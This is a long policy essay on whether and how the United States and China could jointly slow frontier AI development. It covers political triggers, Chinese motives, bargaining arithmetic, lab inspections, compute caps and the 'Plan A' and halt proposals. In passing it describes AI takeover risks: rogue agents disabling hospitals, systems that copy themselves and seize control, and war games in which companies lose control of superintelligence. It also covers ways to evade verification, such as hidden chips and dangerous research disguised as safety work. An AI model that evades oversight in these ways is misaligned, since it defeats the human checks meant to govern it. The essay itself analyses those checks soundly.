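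Even solid public support may not persuade the Senate. Large majorities of Americans favoured a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999, but only 48 senators voted for a treaty to impose one, and 51 voted against. Opponents argued that the United States could not verify compliance, and few voters punished them for opposing the treaty.

### Whom each trigger would move

Mass job losses would probably move Congress first. About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to make protecting workers a priority, with little difference between the parties, according to the AP-NORC poll. Four Republican senators might join the Democrats on a law to help workers, and perhaps on one that slowed development. Trump can't run for president again, so angry voters could pressure him only through his party. The companies would fight limits on development much harder than a tax to compensate workers, which would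 leave their plans largely intact.

A disaster would change opinion among voters and in Congress within weeks. It would also weaken the companies, because lawmakers would be afraid to side with them publicly and few executives would want to challenge a safety order in court. Trump would have to respond, but his response would depend on whom he blamed. If he blamed China, the disaster would narrow the range of agreements the United States could accept.

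If Trump and most Republican senators feared that China was about to overtake the United States, they would shift towards supporting faster development. Companies that now talk about pacing could then drop the subject with few consequences, because they only ever supported slowing down if others did too.

A consensus among security officials that alignment is hard would persuade the fewest voters, but it has the best chance of persuading Trump. Clayton and Hegseth could privately present the problem to him as a threat to American control of its own weapons rather than as a demand from Democrats. If he then asked for a treaty, he could probably win over many of the Republican senators he would need. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might want a deal more but would find it harder to get those Republican votes.

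## What China would need, and whether both would move together

Even if a US president won over the Senate, China would still have to agree. Its leaders have no senate to persuade, but they would have to decide, while Washington was still willing, that a slowdown serves the Communist Party.

### What Beijing wants from AI

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software itself and should mobilise the whole country's resources to do it. American export controls have given him a good argument for self-reliance by showing that a country that depends on foreign chips can lose access to them.

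The Chinese government's main AI programme, the "AI Plus" plan, focuses on putting AI to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 with targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Most of this needs cheap, reliable models rather than superintelligence, so a slowdown that limited development but not deployment would disrupt Chinese plans less than one might expect. It might even disrupt them less than American plans, since American companies have raised money on the promise of far more capable systems.

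The Party also wants political control. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" and their providers to pass security assessments. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the Party regards self-reliance as essential to its own security and to modernising the army, and sees AI as a tool for managing social stability. He writes a newsletter and is not a China specialist, but his list fits the official documents. Most of these interests are stronger reasons to refuse foreign inspectors than to refuse a slower pace.

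Chinese officials have also written about losing control of AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee's 2024 safety framework mentions AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked Trump for coordination so that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Party newspaper, so this is the version that Beijing wanted to publicise.

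Beijing usually pairs this concern with a complaint about technology and trade barriers. After the September summit, a commentary in the state outlet China Economic Net called for AI to be "controlled by people" and also criticised those barriers. Amodei's proposal to coordinate on safety while keeping the chip controls would address only the first of these.

### Youth unemployment and AI layoffs

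Unrest over jobs could put pressure on Beijing as well. China's National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among 16-to-24-year-olds, excluding students, at 18.9 percent in August 2025, the highest rate since the bureau changed its method in 2023. A record 12.2 million students had graduated that summer and the long property slump had weakened hiring, so AI was at most a small part of the cause.

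Officials have started to prepare for AI job losses anyway. Under the AI Plus plan, they are to assess the employment risks of AI and favour uses that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map data collector whose employer dismissed him after automating his work. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's choice and did not give it legal grounds to dismiss him.

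Both responses restrict deployment, as most American remedies would. China's working-age population is shrinking, which gives its leaders a long-term reason to want automation even if it causes trouble now.

If China's leaders decided to restrain the AI industry, they could do it quickly. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in the main school subjects, which destroyed most of a very large industry within months. A Chinese policy can also look fixed until shortly before it changes. In December 2022, days after protests in several cities, the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions. The protests were probably not the only reason, because the virus was already spreading out of control and local governments were short of money.

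### What outsiders cannot see

China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in the summer of 2023, after it reached 21.3 percent, and resumed about five months later with a method that gave lower numbers. A government that keeps unrest secret makes a joint slowdown harder. Domestic harm from racing to develop AI could make restraint attractive to Beijing, but Washington would become more confident of Chinese restraint only if it knew about the harm.

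Outsiders cannot tell how many advanced chips China has, since some were smuggled in, or what its military does with them. They know even less about what Xi hears from his advisers. In an interview published by Shenzhen News (2026), the political scientist Zheng Yongnian says that in relations with Trump, the two leaders now reach a consensus first and their ministries then carry it out. If he is right, outsiders can learn little from ministry statements about what Xi would accept. In October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn.

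Zheng also thinks that an arrangement on AI would be hard to carry out unless companies agreed with it, because they build and run the systems. This is a reason to doubt that Xi could simply order a slowdown, although the Chinese government did restrict tutoring companies without their agreement.

### What happens to the American lead

For any slowdown, the two countries would have to agree on what happens to the American lead, which Epoch AI estimates at about seven months. Three simple designs would affect that lead very differently, assuming both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed.

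| Design | Effect on a seven-month American lead | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Each country stops where it is | It lasts as long as the agreement does | Beijing |
| Both countries halve their pace | China needs 14 months, not seven, to reach today's American level | Beijing, less strongly |
| Both may develop up to today's American level | It disappears after about seven months | Washington |

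A freeze at each country's current level would look to Beijing like containment that China had agreed to. Even slowing both countries equally would make China take longer to catch up. Under a common ceiling, which sounds fair, an American president would have to explain why the United States had stood still while China caught up.

A deal may still be possible. In the earlier example, the leader expected 65 from a race and the laggard 10. Suppose the United States is the leader, and that stopping where they are would be worth 112 to the United States and 8 to China, while a common ceiling would be worth 60 to each. China would reject stopping and the United States would reject the ceiling, because each would expect more from racing. Both would accept a deal worth 80 to the United States and 40 to China, but to reach it they would need something to trade, such as chips, money, or access to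 each other's models.

Access to American chips is the obvious incentive to offer China, but the chips that Washington is willing to sell would probably do little to persuade China to slow down. Trump said in November that he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese customers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get a licence for, because China is building its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Zheng doubts that China would put the best American chips into its most sensitive systems even if Washington offered them. Ending the export controls altogether might be a stronger incentive, but it would help China catch up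 faster, which Washington is trying to prevent.

### Whether China needs information or a better offer

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has tried to design a deal that addresses this problem. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China ban rapid automated research, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Companies publish how they train their models, and others are allowed to catch up with the frontier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this catch-up follows naturally from slower progress and open research.

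On this reasoning, a trailing China has the most to gain. It would get American algorithms without having to steal them, its companies would get time, and it would no longer have to fear that the United States was about to build superintelligence first. If China's leaders don't see this yet, the scenario predicts they will change their minds once the importance of superintelligence becomes obvious.

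Friedman objects that this treats a conflict of interests as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI from an international arrangement that exposed their research, restricted their military and weakened the Party's hold on power. He adds that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Better verification would not help with this, because it shows only whether the parties are keeping a deal, not whether the deal is worth having.

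He is right that fear does not settle who gets what, but he separates information from interests too sharply. In the game described earlier, a higher risk of catastrophe widened the bargaining range because it made racing worse for both sides. A government that learned the risk was higher than it had thought could accept a division it had previously refused, even if its interests had not changed. The Party's preference for its own weaker AI also makes sense only if weaker AI keeps the Party safe, and weaker AI would not protect China from an American system that nobody could control.

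The disagreement is over whether the Party fears losing control of AI more than losing some control of China. No outsider can say with much confidence. If the risk from AI seems distant, Friedman's account of Chinese motives is more plausible, because inspections would threaten secrecy immediately, while superintelligence might not arrive for years. A serious incident in China would make Kokotajlo's account more plausible.

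Washington's side of Friedman's objection also depends on how long the American lead would last, which is uncertain. Letting China catch up is a large concession if the lead would otherwise last, but a small one if Chinese companies would soon close it by copying. The evidence on distillation suggests that copying closes about half of the lead, so Washington would still be giving something up, but less than the full lead. Plan A would also require companies to publish methods that they now try to protect, and Trump has ruled out much weaker forms of openness. Plan A puts its own chances, or those of something like it, at only 5 to 20 percent.

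### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. No second round followed before he left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, the talks have grown out of trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led an exchange on AI shortly before the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it "candid, in-depth and constructive". Using a trade channel helps because the two men already meet regularly and can offer each other something, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips can easily spread to AI.

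The summit then produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's Chinese text of the summit's results lists them together as the seventh of eight points. The text commits the two countries to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI but does not mention limits. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

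Even the incident channel would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably appoint technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the Hugging Face breach might not have been reported through the channel.

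In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued the chip-export rule described earlier. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. The Treasury was therefore leading the talks with China while drafting restrictions against it.

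Trump sounded more open to limits after he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ did not report what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Trump could reconcile limits with his opposition to global regulation by agreeing them only with China. He has not said that any limits would cover the pace of development.

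The clearest result from Shenzhen was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the 2024 agreement appeared in both governments' written accounts, while the new understanding was not in any written statement after the talks. The public knows of it from Bessent's television interview.

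The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two governments had set 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the round took place that day, and neither side is known to have announced any result.

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows (VOA). The Shenzhen outcome mostly supports him, since neither side accepted a measurable limit. Chan similarly told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He added that Trump feels free to talk because of his confidence in the American lead. If so, Chinese success in AI would make Washington less willing to talk while giving Beijing more to offer.

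Both are judging the current relationship, though, and a trigger could change it. Even McGuire says the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. If a shock came later, officials who had already agreed on what counts as an incident, and knew whom to call, could start negotiating much sooner.

### Both under pressure at once

Choussat and Khoja hope the same problems will put pressure on both governments at once. Neither would then have to slow down first, but the problems would have to reach both countries within a fairly short time, both governments would have to blame the pace of AI development for them, and each would have to see that the other was under pressure.

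A shared technical failure could meet these conditions better than unemployment. If rogue agents disabled hospitals in both countries in the same month, each government would know roughly what the other had suffered. Unemployment rises slowly and at different speeds in each country, so American voters and Chinese graduates might be angriest a year apart, and Beijing would try to hide the unrest that followed.

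Simultaneous pressure can also fail even with perfect timing. Both governments could respond by limiting layoffs instead of AI development, or each could blame the other. Washington and Beijing can prepare for such an opportunity, but they can't plan when it will happen, and it doesn't give them an immediate step to take.

### An American slowdown that China is invited to match

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Like ChinaTalk, he thinks regulating American companies would slow China too (80,000 Hours). Washington could begin without Beijing's consent, and an American limit already in force would be better evidence of good faith than speeches.

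The American lead limits how long Washington could wait for an answer. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 14 months. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their present pace because they had less to copy, the lead would last 28 months. A six-month trial would use up three months of the lead in the first case and six weeks in the second. Either loss would matter, but the United States would still be ahead.

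An invitation to slow down would have to give China a reason to accept. If Beijing expected the United States to slow down regardless of what China did, it could keep racing and gain ground. Beijing is most likely to expect this when domestic anger has forced the American slowdown, because Chinese officials would see that Washington could not easily reverse it. They might also suspect American companies of training models in secret, unless the law let someone outside the United States check.

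The approach also requires an American government willing to give up part of its lead with no promise in return. Trump has rejected that, and Bessent's objection that China would not pause applies most to this approach. The government might set that objection aside if it believed American companies were the most dangerous developers.

### An offer with inspectors attached

Choussat and Khoja propose that the United States slow down at home and offer China reciprocal whole-lab inspections. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept, because it would otherwise have no way of knowing that American development was safe. Unlike Kokotajlo's approach, their offer includes a way for each side to check the other from the start.

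Their argument that spies can steal the secrets anyway applies better to American labs than to Chinese ones. They stress that Chinese nationals work in American labs and could come under pressure from Beijing. Few Americans work in Chinese labs, so Washington would learn more from inspections. But Chinese companies are behind and publish many of their models' weights, so they have fewer technical secrets worth protecting. Beijing would probably worry more about other things inspectors might find, such as smuggled chips, work for the military, and messages between companies and Party officials. The offer might have to include an amnesty for chips that China already has.

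Choussat and Khoja say that if either country refused inspections, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. That threat gives Beijing some reason to accept inspections, but it could also ruin the offer, since Beijing may not believe that inspectors are there only to inspect if their government has threatened to sabotage the companies they visit. Tighter export controls would be a safer response to a refusal, but Washington is already tightening them and so has less left to threaten.

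Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, concessions that each side can reverse, and export-control relief that depends on compliance. This would take longer and might not restrain development much at first, but each government could see what the other does with a little access before granting more.

The two American-led approaches could be combined. Congress could order a six-month slowdown and allow an extension only if China accepted matching limits and some inspection. Beijing would have a deadline and could not assume that American restraint would continue without Chinese concessions. The United States would keep at least four months of a seven-month lead. This looks more workable than waiting for pressure on both governments at the same time, but it still needs a president who wants a deal and enough trust in the first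 inspections to justify the extension.

### Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The United States and China could limit their own companies without anyone else's consent, but they would have trouble finding hidden projects without help from the countries in the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory, and Japanese firms supply essential equipment and chemicals. These companies' production and sales records would show how many chips exist and who bought them.

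Friedman expects these governments to bargain for access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits in return for their help, and he criticises Plan A for treating their participation as easy. Even close allies took months to follow when the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect nine months later, and the Netherlands' eleven months later.

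Taiwan would be the hardest case. Its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it, so an agreement that reduced demand for chips could make it less secure. Beijing would refuse to treat Taiwan as a state, and Taipei would not want Chinese inspectors in its factories. Both governments might accept American or other foreign inspectors, if Beijing trusted their figures.

Plan A also calls for American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Mongolia and Canada would both have to agree to host potential targets. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported.

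The United States has already signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, though not to slow AI development. When a reporter asked about the agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service. Suppliers in those countries could help to verify a joint limit, but Beijing would first have to be persuaded that their records would not be used as another way to keep chips from China.

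## Which measures each trigger would make feasible

Washington and Beijing could agree to tell each other about AI accidents while giving up almost nothing. A full halt would require them to give up the next generations of AI and let foreign officials check that nobody was building them. A trigger that creates plenty of support for accident notices may therefore create almost none for a halt. A trigger may also create support for a policy that doesn't slow AI development at all.

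### Six measures in order of what they demand

The starting times in this table are rough, and they assume that both governments already want the measure.

| Measure | What it restrains | Whose consent it needs | What the rival learns | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and shared tests | Nothing directly | Both governments and the companies that report | How models fail and what they can do | Notices in weeks, tests in months |
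| Limits on automated AI research | AI agents that design and train their successors | Both governments, and Congress if a company resists | Little, until someone checks | Weeks, if companies cooperate |
| Whole-lab inspection | Nothing by itself, but it makes other limits checkable | The same | Code, messages and experiments | Weeks to months, longer if it needs a law |
| Training-compute caps with chip accounting | The size of new training runs | The same, and the chip-making countries | Where the chips are and roughly what they do | Weeks for declared data centres, a year or more for a full count |
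| A pause under open research | Capabilities above a shared ceiling | The same, and any countries that host new data centres | Training methods | Training could stop at once, but new data centres take 6 to 18 months |
| A full halt | More capable general AI, and research towards it | Eventually almost every state | Where the chips are and what researchers work on | Months for the largest projects, years worldwide |

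The order reflects the total burden on a government, of which lost secrecy is only one part. A cap on training compute reduces growth more than whole-lab inspection does, but it reveals less, because an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's code.

Even shared tests have technical problems. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government testing another country's model has to know that it is the model the company really uses. Hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help, but today's chips may not withstand tampering by a determined state. For now, each side would mostly have to trust what the other said about which model was being tested.

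### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja want to place inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, but they could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company could grant much of this access by giving inspectors read-only permissions. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records for possible violations, then investigate those in person.

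Inspection slows AI development only if governments attach limits to it. Besides limits on automated research, Choussat and Khoja suggest limits on post-training. Inspectors would measure how much more capable post-training makes a model and examine the training material to see which skills it teaches. Governments could, for example, allow training in medicine or resistance to misuse and forbid training in other skills. These lines would be hard to draw precisely. Choussat and Khoja would allow training on some kinds of code, but training a model to write better code also makes it a better AI researcher. Inspectors would often have to argue with companies about what a dataset was for.

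Inspectors at known companies also can't see a project hidden elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose requiring chip producers to hand over production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the chips each side has declared. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. Whole-lab inspection is therefore of limited use without some chip accounting.

If the companies cooperated, the first inspectors could arrive within weeks. If one refused, the president would probably need a law, and Congress took a year and a half to pass the one for chemical weapons inspections.

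### Plan A

*AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, announced Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, describes a scenario in which the two governments make their deal in 2029 and stop all new training runs for about six months. Meanwhile, they convert existing data centres so they can serve customers but not train models, and begin building new ones that both sides can monitor. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Around 2035, once AI systems match the best human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling. They spend the next few years using huge numbers of these systems for alignment research, in guarded data centres with connections too slow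 to carry a model's weights out. The pause ends in 2040, but it can last longer if alignment proves harder.

Companies would publish the activity logs of their training data centres, while customers' use of AI would stay private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that rival companies and foreign governments would then notice dangerous work almost immediately. Unlike a government inspector, a company would also have a commercial reason to point out a competitor's mistakes.

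The plan lets countries keep building data centres, which creates a danger if the deal fails. A country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have far more chips. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres in third countries. As an alternative or an extra safeguard, the chips could stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so costly that nobody would resort to it over a trade dispute.

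*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want this banned, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique argues that leaders would be unlikely to leave a growing part of their economies vulnerable to a rival on those terms. Experts would disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country that depended less on AI might even gain by destroying the data centres on both sides.

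One of the plan's defenders replies that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invites critics to suggest a better procedure. That may be true, but leaders might still refuse to sign, as the critique points out. An alternative from the researcher Tom Davidson would avoid part of the problem by banning new data centres but allowing better algorithms, so there would be no large stock of extra chips to race with or destroy. Asked about it in an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo calls it reasonable but prefers his own version, because countries can't undo an algorithmic advance the way they can destroy chips.

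Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted Plan A.

### Plan S and the draft agreement to halt

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for stopping AI progress altogether. Companies could keep running existing models and building data centres to serve them, but nobody could create new models. Kokotajlo expects that even then, AI would change the world over the following 20 years about as much as the internet did. He prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that a halt would last, and would consider switching to Plan S if he were convinced that such deals could hold for decades.

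The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what a halt would involve. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit, so the agreement would ban training it again from scratch.

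Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could still do modest research without supervision, but a secret project would have to gather many clusters of this size.

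The agreement would also restrict research. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations will achieve in a little over four years what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, and the thresholds will no longer prevent much. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The ban would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to get accepted in the United States, because it limits what scientists may study.

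An executive council would run the agreement. It would start with just the United States and China and could add other members. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions. Governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed on methods, and after strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and move to the full agreement in stages.

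### How much time political will buys

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they need. Like the AI Futures Project's plan, his Plan A relies on strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the only time available is the leading company's own lead, which he puts at two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

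These are one researcher's estimates, but they show that who has the political will matters as well as how strong it is. Even a very strong reaction would secure only the one to three years of Plan B if it were confined to the United States, and getting a decade would require persuading Beijing as well.

### Anger over jobs favours limits on deployment

The United States doesn't need China's consent to limit the replacement of workers by AI, so anger over jobs gives Congress little reason to accept foreign inspectors. Inspecting Chinese laboratories would not prevent American layoffs, and a senator who voted to let Chinese officials read American companies' code would struggle to explain to angry workers how the vote had helped them.

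Some limits on development could make things worse for workers. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI companies be required to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, which he thinks now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and a government could check compliance fairly easily. But it would also make AI a little cheaper to use, giving employers more reason to replace people with it.

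Plan A has this problem on a much larger scale. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a generous public dividend. Some voters might like that, but people who had supported a slowdown to keep their jobs would feel cheated.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that politicians would respond to public anger by taking over the AI companies, because candidates compete to offer the simplest solution. Public ownership would make a slowdown easier to order later, but a government that took over the companies to please angry workers might well keep developing AI and share out the profits.

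Anger over jobs could indirectly make foreign inspection more feasible. Choussat and Khoja expect that after a domestic shock, the United States could quickly put its own inspectors into its own companies. Letting in foreign inspectors would then be a smaller step, though Congress would still need a reason to take it.

### Belief that alignment is hard can justify exposing secrets

A company's training methods are worth stealing because a rival can use them to build better AI. If both governments believe that nobody could control the resulting system, those secrets lose much of their value. Washington might even want Chinese companies to have American alignment methods, since a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too. A shared belief that alignment is hard therefore means that both governments lose less by being open and gain more from a slowdown, while anger over jobs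 has neither effect. Military secrets would keep their value, so the two sides would still argue about whether inspectors could see work for the armed forces.

The choice of measure then depends on what officials think would solve alignment. Plan A makes sense if people can control AI systems about as capable as themselves and get useful alignment research out of them. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this, because early systems of that kind may be neither aligned nor controllable, and may not solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but creating them would be more dangerous. Officials who accept this argument would want a halt.

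Officials who can't decide between Plan A and a halt could start with inspected limits on automated research. Both plans would stop AI systems from rapidly building their own successors, so supporters of either could accept these limits without giving up their position.

### A disaster favours what governments can do in weeks

After a disaster, the public expects action within weeks. The two governments could share what they know about the cause, stop the largest training runs and send inspectors to check that they have stopped. Kokotajlo points out that this needs no special technology, because inspectors can visit the data centres and touch the chips to confirm that they are cold. But chips that are switched off can't serve customers either, so businesses would immediately press governments to switch them back on.

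An emergency stop can also do harm if nothing better replaces it. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten war games that start with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but did not check what the companies used it for. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and companies raced to superintelligence and lost control of it.

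Plan A also starts with a stop of about six months, but governments use it to build the monitored data centres. A disaster could create the political will for that stop but none for open research or for data centres that a rival can destroy. Unless governments had another plan ready, they would then have to either extend an expensive stop or let AI development resume as before.

### The same two governments under three triggers

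Suppose the United States and China are each considering four measures, and their losses would be the same. Each country would lose 10 units under a limit on replacing workers with AI, 15 under a joint two-month stop to large training runs, 40 under limits on automated research with inspections (25 of them from the loss of secrets), and 100 under a full halt.

A catastrophe would cost each country 200. The two-month stop removes a twentieth of the risk, the inspected limits remove four-fifths and the halt removes nine-tenths. The two governments face one trigger at a time:

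- Anger over jobs leaves the perceived risk at 5 percent. Calming the public is worth 40, which only the limit on replacing workers achieves. A halt earns 10 for preventing some future job losses.
- Belief that alignment is hard raises the perceived risk to 30 percent, but the public is calm.
- A disaster raises the perceived risk to 20 percent. The public also rewards a government with 40 for any measure that addresses the danger within a month. Inspections take four months to set up and a halt takes longer.

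The table gives each measure's benefit minus its cost.

| Measure | Anger over jobs | Belief that alignment is hard | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on replacing workers | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| Two-month stop to large training runs | −14.5 | −12 | 27 |
| Inspected limits on automated research | −32 | 8 | −8 |
| Full halt | −81 | −46 | −64 |

Each trigger makes exactly one measure worthwhile, a different one each time. Inspected limits are only narrowly worthwhile. Beijing would refuse them even at a 30 percent risk if it valued its secrets at 35 instead of 25.

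The halt fails every time, partly because 200 understates the loss from human extinction. If the loss were 2,000, a 10 percent risk would make a halt worth 80 to each country. This supports the argument by Scher and colleagues that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough. But the inspected limits would then be worth 120, so governments would still prefer them unless they thought the limits were much less effective. If the limits removed half the risk instead of four-fifths, they would be worth only 60. To choose a halt, a government would therefore have to both fear extinction and believe that milder measures would fail, which is why Scher and colleagues spend much of their paper arguing against those measures.

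### Whether political will is all that is missing

Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could slow AI down now, with human inspectors, if they wanted to. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined would need years of research and development. But they also say that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace the missing technology, which brings their position closer to Choussat and Khoja's. A government can verify a good deal today if it accepts more intrusion and more lost business.

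Better tools therefore reduce the political will that a measure needs. In the example, governments accept inspected limits once they put the risk above 25 percent. If a new tool cut the loss of secrets from 25 to 10, that threshold would fall to about 16 percent. Governments put the risk at 20 percent after the disaster, so they would then find the limits worth having even if the public had already lost interest.

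Kokotajlo doubts that ordinary auditors would be good enough, though some of his co-authors disagreed. A company could do forbidden work between monthly visits, or keep auditors away from parts of its research. Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would avoid both problems because they would be there all the time and see nearly everything. They would still face Kokotajlo's other objection, that a company could present dangerous research as harmless safety work and only an expert would notice. Few people have that expertise, and many of them work for the companies that the inspectors would be watching.

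Hidden chips are a bigger gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes that algorithmic progress slows too. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after about four years the hidden chips could do what all of today's chips can do now. Open research would make this worse, because a secret project could use the published methods.

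Kokotajlo replies that if a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence within two years, today's companies could do it in months with their giant data centres. Anyone who is very afraid of secret projects should therefore be even more afraid of having no deal. This is a good argument for accepting imperfect verification, but it would not persuade a president who thinks American companies are safe and Chinese ones are not.

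Choussat and Khoja are therefore right that governments could start without new technology. They could stop training runs, inspect known companies and count most of the chips. But this would expose so many secrets and lose companies so much business that governments would accept it only after an exceptionally strong trigger, and it would still leave some chips unaccounted for.

### What preparation would change

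Building the equipment is the slow part. Kokotajlo thinks that new, monitored data centres would take six to 18 months in a crash programme. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could confirm what the chip is doing without revealing the details. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If governments started only after a disaster, the public would probably have lost interest before any of this was ready.

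The most useful measure to prepare might be a way to stop training without switching chips off. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, but they exchange much less when answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the chips could still serve customers but not train large models efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would also expose few secrets, because inspectors would need access to the machines but not to the code.

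For deeper inspections, Kokotajlo suggests an AI auditor. Chinese officials would plug a device into an American company's network, and their AI would read everything but report only whether the company had broken the rules. The Americans would then destroy the device, and American auditors would do the same in China. This technology doesn't really exist yet, and each side would have to be sure that the device could not secretly send information out. If it worked, it would make whole-lab inspection much easier to accept.

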